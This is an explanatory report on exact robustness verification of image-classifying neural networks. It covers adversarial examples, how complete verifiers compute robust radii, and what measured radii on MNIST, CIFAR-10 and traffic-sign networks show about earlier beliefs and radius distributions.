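# What exact robustness numbers revealed about trained neural networks

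## What is an exact robustness number, and what was it expected to show?

An exact robustness number is the proven distance from a neural network's input to the nearest altered input that the network gets wrong. The networks here are image classifiers. They use layers of simple arithmetic to turn the brightness values of an image's pixels into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled images. Nearly all exact numbers come from small networks, most of which classify images from MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, is the usual next choice for harder tests.

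The subject goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that hardly perceptible changes to an image could make accurate networks misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues named such altered inputs adversarial examples. Random changes do far less harm. On MNIST, the network still classified about half the digits correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hard for a person to read, while tailored changes of about 0.06 per pixel brought its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues also defined the quantity that matters here, the smallest change that turns a given image into a given wrong label. They considered it hard to compute exactly, so they approximated it.

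That approximation is an attack, which can show that an adversarial example exists but can't rule one out. If an attack finds one at distance 0.1, the nearest is at 0.1 or closer. If it finds none, either none exists or the attack missed it.

### Distances, radii and kinds of training

This report measures how much an image has changed in two ways. The l-infinity distance is the largest change made to any single pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so within a distance of 0.1 every pixel can change by up to 0.1 at once. The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.01 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L1 distance of 7.84, while turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both. Distances below are l-infinity unless L1 is named.

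Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason to use l-infinity. Digital images often store brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, and a sensible classifier should ignore a change that moves every pixel by less than one step. They also noted that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can easily read the digits even when pixels change by as much as 0.25. An l-infinity distance of 0.1 is therefore modest for a digit but large for a photograph. Neither of the two distance measures matches human perception very well. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, said that choosing the right measure is difficult and used these two for consistency with earlier work.

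The exact robust radius of an input is the largest distance within which no adversarial example exists. Papers also call it critical epsilon or, up to measurement precision, minimum adversarial distortion. The targeted radius is the same distance when only adversarial examples classified as one chosen wrong class count, such as a 7 classified as a 1. The exact robust radius is the smallest targeted radius over all wrong classes.

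Most papers report a coarser measure called robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change up to a stated radius. Some papers exclude inputs that the network misclassifies even without any change, which makes the figure higher. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Bosman, Berger and colleagues objected that robust accuracy hides too much, because researchers must pick the radius in advance and two networks with equal robust accuracy at 0.1 may differ greatly at 0.12. They preferred the robustness distribution, which is the spread of one network's exact robust radii over a set of inputs.

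Training changes these radii, and three kinds of training matter here. All of them work on a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label. Standard training makes the average loss small on unchanged images and does nothing else. Adversarial training adds an opponent. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the goal is

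min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its label, L for the loss, and δ for any change up to a permitted size. Computing the inner maximum exactly costs far too much, so training makes do with what a gradient attack turns up. A gradient attack searches for adversarial examples by following the slope of the network's output, and it proves nothing when it fails. Certified training approaches the same maximum from the other side: it minimises a provable bound on the worst-case error, or an approximation of one.

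Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound. The true worst-case loss cannot exceed the upper bound, so only certified training guarantees a limit on it, however well adversarial training works in practice.

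### How a verifier answers one question

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that no adversarial example lies within a stated radius of an input or finds one. Each query consists of a network, an image, a radius and a time limit, and it ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. The yearly competition for these tools awards 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, gives none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

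The question is hard because of ReLUs, the simple units used in most of the networks studied. A ReLU is "on" when its input is positive, which it passes through unchanged, and "off" when its input is negative, which it turns into zero. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method for optimising linear quantities under linear constraints, finds the worst change quickly. But n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of states. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Approximation can also be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for L1 distance can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the truth, where n is the number of neurons.

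Practical verifiers don't have to check most combinations of ReLU states because those combinations never occur. A verifier first computes bounds on the input of each ReLU over all permitted versions of the image. If both bounds have the same sign, the unit is stable, meaning it stays on or stays off, and there is nothing to split. Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs largely because so many of the units were stable. For the rest, many current tools use branch and bound. They split a problem into simpler ones, try to prove each part safe with a bound that is quick to compute, and split again wherever the proof fails.

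An incomplete verifier computes only a fast bound. It can prove an image safe, but when the bound is too loose, it can't determine whether the image is safe. Weng and colleagues compared their fast bounds with exact distances on small networks and found that the two differed by a factor of two to three, while the bounds were more than 10,000 times faster to compute.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

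Take an "image" of two pixels, x1 and x2, and a network with two classes. Its logit margin, the raw score for the chosen class minus the next highest score, is

g = 1 + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

and the answer flips once g drops below zero. Call the two units A = ReLU(x1 − x2) and B = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). At the input (0.5, 0.2), A receives 0.3 and is on, B receives −0.3 and is off, and g = 1.3. How far can the pixels move before the answer changes? There are four combinations to go through.

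- **A off, B off.** Here g = 1 everywhere, so there are no adversarial examples.
- **A on, B off.** Now g = 1 + x1 − x2. A is on only where x1 is at least x2, so g never falls below 1.
- **A off, B on.** The formula becomes g = 3 − 2·x1 − 2·x2, which reaches zero when x1 + x2 = 1.5. With A off, x2 must be at least as large as x1, so x2 has to climb to 0.75 or more. That is a change of at least 0.55, and the point (0.75, 0.75) achieves it.
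- **A on, B on.** The formula becomes g = 3 − x1 − 3·x2. Raising both pixels by r lowers it the most, to 1.9 − 4r, which hits zero at r = 0.475. The point is (0.975, 0.675), where A receives 0.3 and B receives 0.65, so both really are on.

The exact robust radius is the smallest distance, 0.475. At (0.975, 0.675) the two classes tie, and any further step in the same direction changes the answer. In L1, the nearest tie is instead at (0.75, 0.75), which needs a total change of 0.8, compared with 0.95 for (0.975, 0.675). A search that follows the slope of g at (0.5, 0.2) starts in a different direction, because B is off there and doesn't affect the slope.

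In the same network, the bounds show that A stays on and B stays off up to a radius of 0.15, so only one case needs checking. At a radius of 0.45, both units are unstable. A crude bound takes the worst value of each unit separately, 0 for A and 0.6 for B, and guarantees only that g is at least −0.2. No single input produces both values, and the true minimum at that radius is 0.1. An incomplete verifier built on this bound could certify a radius of at most 0.4, while the case split gives the exact radius of 0.475.

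### From answers to a radius, and what timeouts do

A yes-or-no verifier can still locate 0.475 by binary search. This works because a proof at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius remains valid at every larger one. The search starts with 0 as safe and 1 as unsafe, then tests the midpoint. At 0.5 the verifier returns a counterexample, for instance (1, 0.7), where g = −0.1. At 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.46875 it returns proofs, and at 0.484375 it finds another counterexample. These six queries place the radius between about 0.469 and 0.484. Ten queries narrow the interval to less than 0.001, the precision at which Carlini and colleagues stopped their searches. They also saved queries by starting from an adversarial example that an attack had already found, instead of from an arbitrary large distance.

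If the verifier runs out of time at every radius it tries between 0.4375 and 0.5, we still know that the true radius lies in that interval. The interval between the largest radius proven safe and the smallest radius at which an adversarial example was found is called the bracket, and it can become wide on larger networks.

The end of the bracket that a paper reports affects its averages. After a timeout, Carlini and colleagues recorded the smallest distance at which they had found an adversarial example, so their averages over all searches are, if anything, too large. Bosman and colleagues recorded the largest radius they had proven safe, so their averages tend to be too small. They tested radii on a grid from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with an hour for each query. If 0.003 is safe and 0.005 is not, they record 0.003. On twelve MNIST networks with standard training, failed queries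 widened the bracket in only 61 of 2,301 searches. On the more complex networks in the same study, failures were more common and the bounds looser. Dropping the unfinished searches does not solve the problem, because the images whose searches finish may well differ from the rest.

The word "exact" needs a further caveat because verifiers compute in floating point, the rounded arithmetic of ordinary computers. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Even a flawless proof usually applies to the network as a function on real numbers, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks in *No Soundness in the Real World* that behave differently once deployed, depending on the precision and order of the machine's operations.

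### What researchers believed

Early explanations of adversarial examples relied on attacks and argument. Several of them imply something about distances, so exact radii are a useful test of them.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. To explain how a network could generalise well to new images and still fail right next to them, they suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one sits near virtually every test image. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the analogy with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but misclassifies every rational. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so the classifier looks perfect even though there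 are errors arbitrarily close to every number it gets right.

Taken literally, that idea would make every exact robust radius zero. But a ReLU network is continuous, so the radius cannot be zero where the margin is positive. A looser, testable version is that adversarial examples lie close to nearly every image but fill very little of the space around it. A radius measures how close they are, not how much of that space they fill. Szegedy and colleagues did not overstate the idea, and they left the question of how often adversarial examples appear to future research.

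A year later Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy himself, rejected the pocket explanation. They traced a network's scores along a line leading away from an image and found wrong answers in long unbroken stretches. They argued that networks behave too linearly, so many tiny pixel changes that each push the score the same way add up to a large change in the score. If a network stays close to linear all the way out to the nearest adversarial example, the slope at the image should roughly predict the exact radius. Both explanations predict short distances, so a short distance alone is not evidence for one over the other.

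The next belief is that attacks find changes close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. They started the attack from 100,000 random points for each of five example images. The runs ended at many different places but at very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse changes than theirs did, though they acknowledged that gradient methods might miss isolated points that were much worse. Their evidence was about how high the loss goes within a fixed distance, while an exact radius checks a related claim, that the closest adversarial example an attack finds is nearly the closest there is.

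Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, random or vanishingly small, which made attacks miss adversarial examples that still existed. With attacks adapted to the problem, the three researchers broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it was not among the seven, and Athalye and colleagues believed that its gradients were sound, but that judgement too was based on attacks. Carlini and colleagues, in a text revised after these results, wrote that the cycle of broken defences cast doubt on any new one. They listed it as an open question whether adversarial training raises robustness against all attacks or only stops the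 current ones. An exact radius can settle that for a given network and image, because it does not depend on any attack.

The belief that a confident prediction is a safe one has less published support. Confidence is the probability that a network assigns to its chosen class. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) argued, from experiments on rejecting adversarial examples, that adversarial training makes confidence useful as a discriminator. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) makes the clearest claim about distance. It offers a proof that a network has low confidence only near its decision boundaries, where its answer changes. The proof measures distance in feature space, among the values that feed the network's final layer. A small change in pixels can be a large change in those values, so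 the proof does not directly establish anything about the exact robust radius. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that one network gave wrong answers to adversarial examples with an average confidence of 97.6%, but they measured that confidence after the images had been changed. Finding out whether higher confidence on the unchanged image goes along with a larger radius requires measured radii.

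## How close is the nearest adversarial example when a network is trained normally?

Small MNIST networks with standard training have an average exact robust radius of roughly 0.03 to 0.07 when they are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. For a typical digit, changing every pixel by about 7 to 17 of the 255 steps of grey is therefore enough to cause an error. The average radius was about twice as large for two convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. Networks for colour images had far smaller radii, although verifiers could seldom determine them exactly.

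### The 2017 measurements and their two biases

Carlini and colleagues used a very small network with three layers of 24 units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They picked ten test images arbitrarily and ran 90 searches, looking for each image's nearest adversarial example in each of the nine wrong classes. Their verifier, Reluplex, could handle a few hundred units at most at the time. It finished 38 of the searches, and the targeted radii in those averaged 0.038, or about 10 grey levels. Including the other 52 at the best distance found before the timeout raises the average to 0.061, or about 16 grey levels.

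The lower figure is too low for the whole set because the searches that finished were the ones with close adversarial examples. The distances found by the attack, from which the searches started, averaged 0.042 in the finished searches and 0.063 over all 90, so they must have averaged about 0.078 in the 52 unfinished ones, nearly twice as far. The unfinished searches probably took longer because a larger region around the image leaves more ReLUs unstable, and Tjeng and colleagues found that solving time depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total number.

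The same bias is far worse in L1. Carlini and colleagues had to give Reluplex an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, and only 6 of 90 searches finished. The distances from those six averaged 1.73, less than the distance produced by turning two black pixels white, while the best distances over all 90 averaged 7.49. Carlini and colleagues left this group out of their conclusions because six cases were too few.

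The figure of 0.061, by contrast, is too high. In the finished searches, the verifier found distances about a tenth shorter than the attack's, but in the 52 unfinished ones it barely moved the average from its starting point. If those 52 distances had also shrunk by a tenth, the average over all 90 would be about 0.057. This is a guess, but it suggests that the true average of the targeted radii is closer to 0.06 than to 0.04.

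Even a perfect average of these 90 distances would overstate how far away the nearest error is, because each search was limited to one wrong class. Suppose a 7 turns into a 1 at a distance of 0.03, into a 9 at 0.05, and into each of the other seven digits at 0.08. Its targeted radii average 0.071, but its exact robust radius is 0.03 because a change of that size is enough for the network to misread it.

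Despite both problems, the exact robust radius for these ten images and this network averages at most 0.061. An image's exact robust radius can't exceed the average of its nine targeted radii, and no targeted radius can exceed the smallest distance found for that target. It's unclear whether the average exact radius is also below 0.038, because the 38 finished searches may come mostly from a few easy images.

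Tjeng and colleagues avoided the bias of averaging only over finished searches by using a verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex on this task. They ran every search to completion on small MNIST networks and averaged over 100 samples, though their distances were still targeted. In l-infinity, the best bound from incomplete verifiers was less than half the exact distance, so a network robust up to 0.1 would have looked robust up to 0.05 at most. The gap grew with depth. A short certified distance from a fast method may therefore reflect a loose bound more than a fragile network.

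### Twelve MNIST networks, any wrong class

The 2025 study by Bosman and colleagues avoids the targeted bias because it counts adversarial examples in any wrong class. The table gives its test-image results for the 12 fully connected networks with standard training. For each network, the study used the first 100 images of the MNIST test set, excluding any that the network already misclassified.

| Network | Test accuracy | Images measured | Smallest radius | Mean radius |
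|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn | 75.7% | 76 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| net_256x2 | 99.5% | 100 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| net | 99.6% | 99 | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| relu_3_50 | 96.2% | 98 | 0.005 | 0.052 |
| relu_3_100 | 96.8% | 97 | 0.003 | 0.057 |
| relu_9_100 | 95.6% | 95 | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| relu_6_100 | 96.8% | 98 | 0.009 | 0.063 |
| net_256x6 | 97.8% | 98 | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| net_256x4 | 99.0% | 99 | 0.011 | 0.067 |
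| relu_6_200 | 96.9% | 98 | 0.005 | 0.067 |
| relu_9_200 | 95.6% | 97 | 0.003 | 0.067 |
| relu_4_1024 | 94.1% | 97 | 0.003 | 0.068 |

The average of the 12 means is 0.055, or 14 grey levels. The network closest in size to the 2017 network is relu_3_50, which has about 42,000 weights. Its mean of 0.052 is below the ceiling of 0.061. The two studies used different images, so the agreement is only rough.

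These radii are the lower ends of brackets, so the true means are slightly higher, though not by much. For nn and relu_4_1024, the brackets on test images had an average width of only 0.002 and 0.003. (A second table in the same article gives these two networks test means of 0.031 and 0.073, so the third decimal place deserves little trust.)

Bosman and colleagues checked whether 100 images were enough to estimate the mean by testing five of the networks on 400 more training images, and no mean changed by more than 0.005. A typical image has a slightly smaller radius than the mean, because a minority of images with large radii raises the mean. On the training images, for example, the network called net has a mean of 0.042, but only 49% of its images withstand every change of up to 0.04, so the median is just below 0.04.

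Every network in the table has at least one test image with a proven radius of 0.011 or less, which is under three grey levels. For nn and net_256x6 the minimum is 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. High accuracy doesn't protect a network either, since the two most accurate networks in the table have the second and third lowest mean radii.

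Two convolutional networks in the same article, also given standard training on MNIST, have mean radii much larger than 0.05. The mean is at least 0.138 for convSmall over 93 test images and at least 0.127 for convMedG over 100. The proofs were harder to complete, and more than three quarters of the images had at least one failed query inside the bracket. The brackets were on average 0.012 and 0.016 wide, which puts the upper averages at about 0.150 and 0.143. Failed queries therefore cannot explain the difference between these networks and the fully connected ones. The convSmall mean also leaves out six test images on which no query succeeded, but six images out of 99 are too few to account for the difference.

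### Colour images: close, but how close?

For colour images, Bosman and colleagues measured three standard-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and four on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. They drew 100 test images from each and again kept only the correctly classified ones. The grid here started at zero and rose in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. In the table, an image counts as unsolved if no query about it succeeded at any radius.

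| Network | Dataset | Unsolved images | Mean radius proven safe | Average bracket width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar_7_1024 | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| conv_big | CIFAR-10 | 22% | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| resnet_4b | CIFAR-10 | 19% | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| gtsrb_6_256 | GTSRB | 0% | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| gtsrb_7_1024 | GTSRB | 0% | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| gtsrb_cnn_deep_game | GTSRB | 0% | none found | 0.016 |
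| gtsrb_cnn_vnncomp23 | GTSRB | 0% | none found | 0.013 |

A proven radius of zero carries no information, because any image the network classifies correctly is safe at distance zero. The lower ends of these brackets are therefore almost uninformative for five of the seven networks. The upper ends are much better evidence, because each comes from an actual adversarial example, which remains valid despite timeouts elsewhere. Adding the last two columns gives the average distance of the nearest adversarial example found, which ranges from about 0.004 for resnet_4b to about 0.017 for gtsrb_7_1024, or from one to a little over four grey levels.

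On the images the verifier could handle, the nearest adversarial examples for the CIFAR-10 networks are roughly a tenth to a third as far away as is typical for the fully connected MNIST networks. The figures can't be used to distinguish a network with an average radius of 0.0005 from one with 0.003, a difference that would matter a great deal when comparing two CIFAR-10 networks. They also give no information about the 19% to 30% of CIFAR-10 images that went unsolved.

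We also can't safely assume that the unsolved images are the ones with distant adversarial examples, as in 2017, because most failures here were errors rather than timeouts. Searches on resnet_4b's training and test images produced 5 timeouts and 3,728 other errors, and conv_big and cifar_7_1024 showed a similar pattern. We learn less about an image from a search that crashes or runs out of memory than from one that runs out of time. Bosman and colleagues dropped the CIFAR-10 networks from their further analysis, which seems right.

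### Why the distances are so short

A simple calculation produces distances of about the right size. Assume that the logit margin m changes linearly as the pixels change, at least as far as the nearest adversarial example. Let gᵢ be the slope for pixel i, meaning the amount by which the margin rises per unit of added brightness. If every pixel may move by up to r, the most harmful choice is to darken the pixels with positive slopes and brighten those with negative ones, each by the full r. Pixel i then lowers the margin by r·|gᵢ|, and the answer changes when these reductions add up to m:

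r = m / (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the margin is 2 and the average absolute slope is 0.05, the absolute slopes sum to 39.2 and the radius is 2 / 39.2 = 0.051. Turning one pixel from black to white shifts the margin by only 0.05, a fortieth of the total, but the radius is small because 784 small effects add up to reduce the margin. This example illustrates the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. Its margin and slope were chosen to show the scale, not measured on any of the networks above.

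The radius formula includes the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. With the same margin and average slope, the radius falls to 0.013. Real CIFAR-10 networks have their own margins and slopes, so the number of values can't fully explain their smaller radii, but its effect is in the observed direction.

Three things limit how far the formula can be trusted.

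A network with ten classes has nine margins, one for each rival class, and each margin has its own slopes. Applying the formula to all nine and taking the smallest result gives the estimate of the exact robust radius. The smallest result doesn't always come from the runner-up. If a third class trails by 3 instead of 2 but its slopes are twice as steep, its distance is 3 / 78.4 = 0.038, which is smaller than the runner-up's 0.051.

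Pixels also can't go below 0 or above 1, a limit that Tjeng and colleagues build into their definition of a valid adversarial example. Much of an MNIST image is pure black, and a black pixel can only get brighter, so it contributes nothing when the attack would need to darken it. If that applied to half of the 784 pixels in the example, the sum of usable slopes would halve and the radius would double to 0.102. Photographs have far fewer pixels at exactly 0 or 1, so the limit increases their radius less.

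Finally, ReLUs switch on and off as the input changes, which changes the slopes. In the two-pixel network from the previous section, the input (0.5, 0.2) has a margin of 1.3 and slopes of 1 and −1, so the formula gives a radius of 1.3 / 2 = 0.65. The exact radius is 0.475, because a unit that is off at the starting point switches on and makes the margin fall faster. The formula can also underestimate the radius, when a unit that was lowering the margin switches off. It can therefore explain the typical size of the radius but can't replace a verifier for any particular image.

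### Do the classes simply lie close together?

Nearby adversarial examples would be unavoidable if images of different classes were nearly identical. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, their exact robust radii can't add up to more than D. Otherwise, some image between them would lie within both radii, and the network would have to assign it two different classes. At least one of the radii is therefore no larger than D/2 for any network.

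For MNIST that limit is high, close to 0.5. Nearly every pixel is either fully inked or blank, and images of two different digits will normally have at least one pixel that is fully inked in one and blank in the other, which makes D close to 1. Moving every pixel to mid-grey changes no pixel by more than 0.5 and turns every image into the same grey square. A network can assign that square only one class, so images of every other class have a radius of at most 0.5.

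For networks trained normally, the nearest adversarial example is at about a tenth of this limit. The limit doesn't prove that a network could be much more robust and stay accurate, since drawing a boundary midway between known images is easier than drawing one that also works for new images. But Bosman and colleagues report that an adversarially trained version of convMedG kept 98.8% test accuracy on MNIST with an average proven radius of 0.288, so the digits themselves don't force a network to fail at 0.05.

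L-infinity separation is a weak notion of being far apart, since a single speck of ink can put two otherwise identical images at a distance of 1. This hardly matters here, because the radii are measured the same way.

### Random noise and the "rare pockets"

The linear calculation also shows why random changes do so little damage. If each pixel in the earlier example with a margin of 2 is randomly made brighter or darker by 0.051, it still shifts the margin by about 0.0026, but most of the shifts cancel. The sum of 784 shifts with random signs is typically only √784 = 28 times a single shift, or about 0.07 instead of 2. For random changes to typically shift the margin by 2, each pixel would have to move by 28 × 0.051 = 1.43, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

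A linear model correctly predicts that a network can withstand much larger random changes than tailored ones, though it can't be accurate over such distances. The MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues partly withstood noise around 17 times as large as the tailored changes that defeated it completely, while the model predicts a factor of 28. The gap between random and worst-case changes grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so testing a network with random noise becomes less informative as images get larger.

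What is left, then, of the belief that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets, scattered as densely as the rational numbers?

Adversarial examples are not dense around the images tested. Bosman and colleagues found a proven radius for each image they tried on each of the 12 MNIST networks, 2,301 cases in all. The smallest radius was 0.001, and most were far larger. Each one defines a box around the image that contains no adversarial examples. Continuity had already ruled out a radius of zero wherever the margin is positive, but it still allowed radii too small to matter in practice. The average radius was 14 grey levels, which is large enough to matter.

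The weaker claim, that nearly every image has an adversarial example fairly close by, is well supported for these networks. In the same study, a projected gradient descent attack with a limit of 0.2 cut relu_4_1024's accuracy from 93.8% to 0.1% and nn's from 75.4% to zero.

Radii are a poorer guide to how rare adversarial examples are. Random sampling can miss adversarial examples even when they fill a large region rather than small isolated pockets. In the linear model, they fill everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Suppose every pixel in the example varies at random by up to 0.1, nearly twice the exact radius. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, the chance of crossing the boundary is below 1 in 10^44.

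Both pictures are therefore compatible with the short radii and with the observation Szegedy and colleagues started from, that random sampling almost never finds an adversarial example near an image. The two pictures differ in the shape of the region beyond the nearest adversarial example, which an exact radius does not measure. Goodfellow and colleagues traced long unbroken stretches of wrong answers in that region, which count against isolated pockets.

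## How much does the distance vary across a test set?

The exact robust radius varies widely between images, even within one network. For relu_9_200, one of the 12 fully connected MNIST networks in the previous section, the radii of the training images had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038, more than half the mean.

These figures come from the 2025 study by Bosman and colleagues. They chose networks that verification researchers already used widely, so that the choice of architecture would not bias the results. Besides the test images, they measured the first 100 training images of MNIST, again leaving out the misclassified ones. They ran 1,147 searches on training images and 1,154 on test images, all with the same grid of radii 0.002 apart and the same one-hour limit per query. They ran two queries at a time for each image, at different radii, and the first to finish often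 made the other unnecessary. A training image took about 12 queries on average.

### A few fragile images and a long tail

Using a statistical test, Bosman and colleagues could not reject a log-normal distribution of radii for 11 of the 12 networks. A quantity is log-normal when its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Values above twice the median are then as likely as values below half of it, so most values cluster at the low end and a few are much larger.

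Suppose a network's radii are log-normal with a median of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm. The share of images with a radius below r is

Φ( (ln r − ln 0.04) / 0.5 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For r = 0.012, about three grey levels, the expression in brackets is −2.41, and Φ gives 0.8%. The mean is 0.04 × e^(0.5²/2) = 0.045. The 95th percentile is 0.04 × e^(1.645 × 0.5) = 0.091, and the 5th percentile is 0.018. Between the most fragile twentieth of the images and the most robust twentieth there is therefore a factor of at least five.

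The example is invented, but its spread is realistic, with a standard deviation 0.53 times the mean. Bosman and colleagues give standard deviations for five of their networks, and on the original training images the same ratio ranges from 0.41 for net_256x2 to 0.73 for nn.

### Which network is more robust depends on the radius

If two networks differ in both their typical radius and the spread of their radii, one can have higher robust accuracy at small radii and lower robust accuracy at larger ones. This happened with net and relu_4_1024, which Bosman and colleagues compared at 0.012, a radius that other researchers often use, and at 0.04. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison with ten times as many images.

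| Radius | Study | net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2025, up to 100 training images | 100% | 93% |
| 0.012 | 2024, up to 1,000 images | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.04 | 2025, up to 100 training images | 49% | 66% |
| 0.04 | 2024, up to 1,000 images | 40.4% | 71.9% |

At 0.04 the difference is large in both studies. At 0.012 the gap in the larger sample is only 0.9 percentage points, which chance could easily produce among 1,000 images.

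But these percentages must leave out images that a network misclassifies before any perturbation, because relu_4_1024 classified at most 935 of its 1,000 images correctly and could not otherwise reach 93.9%. If we count those images as failures, relu_4_1024 drops to about 88% at 0.012, while net stays between 92% and 94%. The ranking then does flip, by a fair amount each way.

The ranking of relu_4_1024 and net_256x6 also depends on the radius. On the training images, relu_4_1024 had higher robust accuracy than net_256x6 at radii below 0.06 and lower robust accuracy from 0.08 upwards. But relu_4_1024 had higher robust accuracy than nn at every radius.

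In the log-normal model, the failure curves of two networks with different spreads always cross exactly once. The example network has a median of 0.04 and a spread of 0.5, and a second network might have a median of 0.06 and a spread of 0.9. At a radius of 0.012, the first fails on 0.8% of images and the second on 3.7%. At 0.04, the first fails on 50% and the second on 33%. The curves cross at 0.024, where both networks fail on about 15% of images. If a paper reports robust accuracy at only one radius, either network could appear more robust, depending on whether that radius is above or below 0.024.

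### How good is the evidence for a log-normal shape?

Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the measured cumulative curve with the theoretical one. Each curve shows, for every radius, the share of images whose distance is below it. The test takes the largest vertical gap between the curves and rejects the theory when that gap is too large to be chance. At the usual 5% level, the limit for n images is about 1.36/√n, or 14 percentage points for 97 images.

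This limit is valid only if the theoretical curve was fixed in advance, which it wasn't here, because nobody knew the median and spread of the radii beforehand. Bosman and colleagues show log-normal curves fitted to the same radii, and a fitted curve runs closer to its data than one chosen independently. Lilliefors published lower limits for this situation in 1967, and for 97 images his limit is about 9 points. Bosman and colleagues don't mention using his limits. If they used the standard limit, the test was much too lenient, and "not rejected for 11 of 12" is weak support for a log-normal distribution. The one rejection, for net_256x4, would then be stronger evidence against it than it looks, because such a lenient test hardly ever rejects a distribution that is log-normal.

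A limit of 14 points also makes it hard to tell a log-normal curve from a normal one. In the example above, a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation is never more than 10 points away from the log-normal curve. This matters for a disagreement between two papers. Bosman and colleagues report that J. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification*, found what seemed to be normal distributions for some MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and present their own result as contradicting this. The two results may not conflict. J. Liu and colleagues studied different networks and got their radii from incomplete verification. Its bounds can be looser for some images than for others, and this alone can change the shape of the distribution.

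Bosman and colleagues measured 400 extra training images for five of the networks, and on this larger sample the radii no longer passed the test for a log-normal distribution. They blamed the test, which they called overly conservative for large samples and for discrete data. They were wrong about large samples, because a larger sample makes the test better at detecting a real misfit.

 

The second half has some merit. On a grid of 0.002, up to 4.5% of the images in the example would share one recorded radius, so the measured curve would rise in jumps of up to 4.5 points. These jumps can be a large fraction of the standard limit, which is 6.8 points for 400 images.

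In the master's thesis *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Kielhöfer (2024) used about 1,000 test images for each of three networks and concluded that the distribution is "not log-normal, but close to it". The evidence came from an estimator that assumes a log-normal distribution and estimates the radius that 5% of images fall below. When it used about 30 images at a time, its intervals overlapped the interval from the full sample in 95, 81 and 86 of 100 attempts, depending on the network. Some of the misses may be due to the estimator itself, which often stopped early because the computed probability of the data had reached zero. Kielhöfer attributed this to the log-normal assumption. A log-normal distribution gives every range of positive radii some probability, so an exact zero can only come from rounding in the computation.

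The 2024 robust accuracies allow a simpler check of whether the radii are log-normal. For relu_4_1024, 6.1% of images have a radius below 0.012 and 28.1% have one below 0.04. Only one log-normal curve passes through both points, and its mean is 0.18. The measured mean is about 0.07, so the radii of this network can't be log-normal over their whole range. The same calculation for net gives a mean of 0.042, which agrees well with the measured 0.038 to 0.042.

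A log-normal fits relu_4_1024 poorly at the low end, where the network has more fragile images than the fitted curve predicts. A test on 100 images would probably miss this, because even if 6% of the images lie where the curve puts none, the gap is 6 percentage points, less than half the standard limit.

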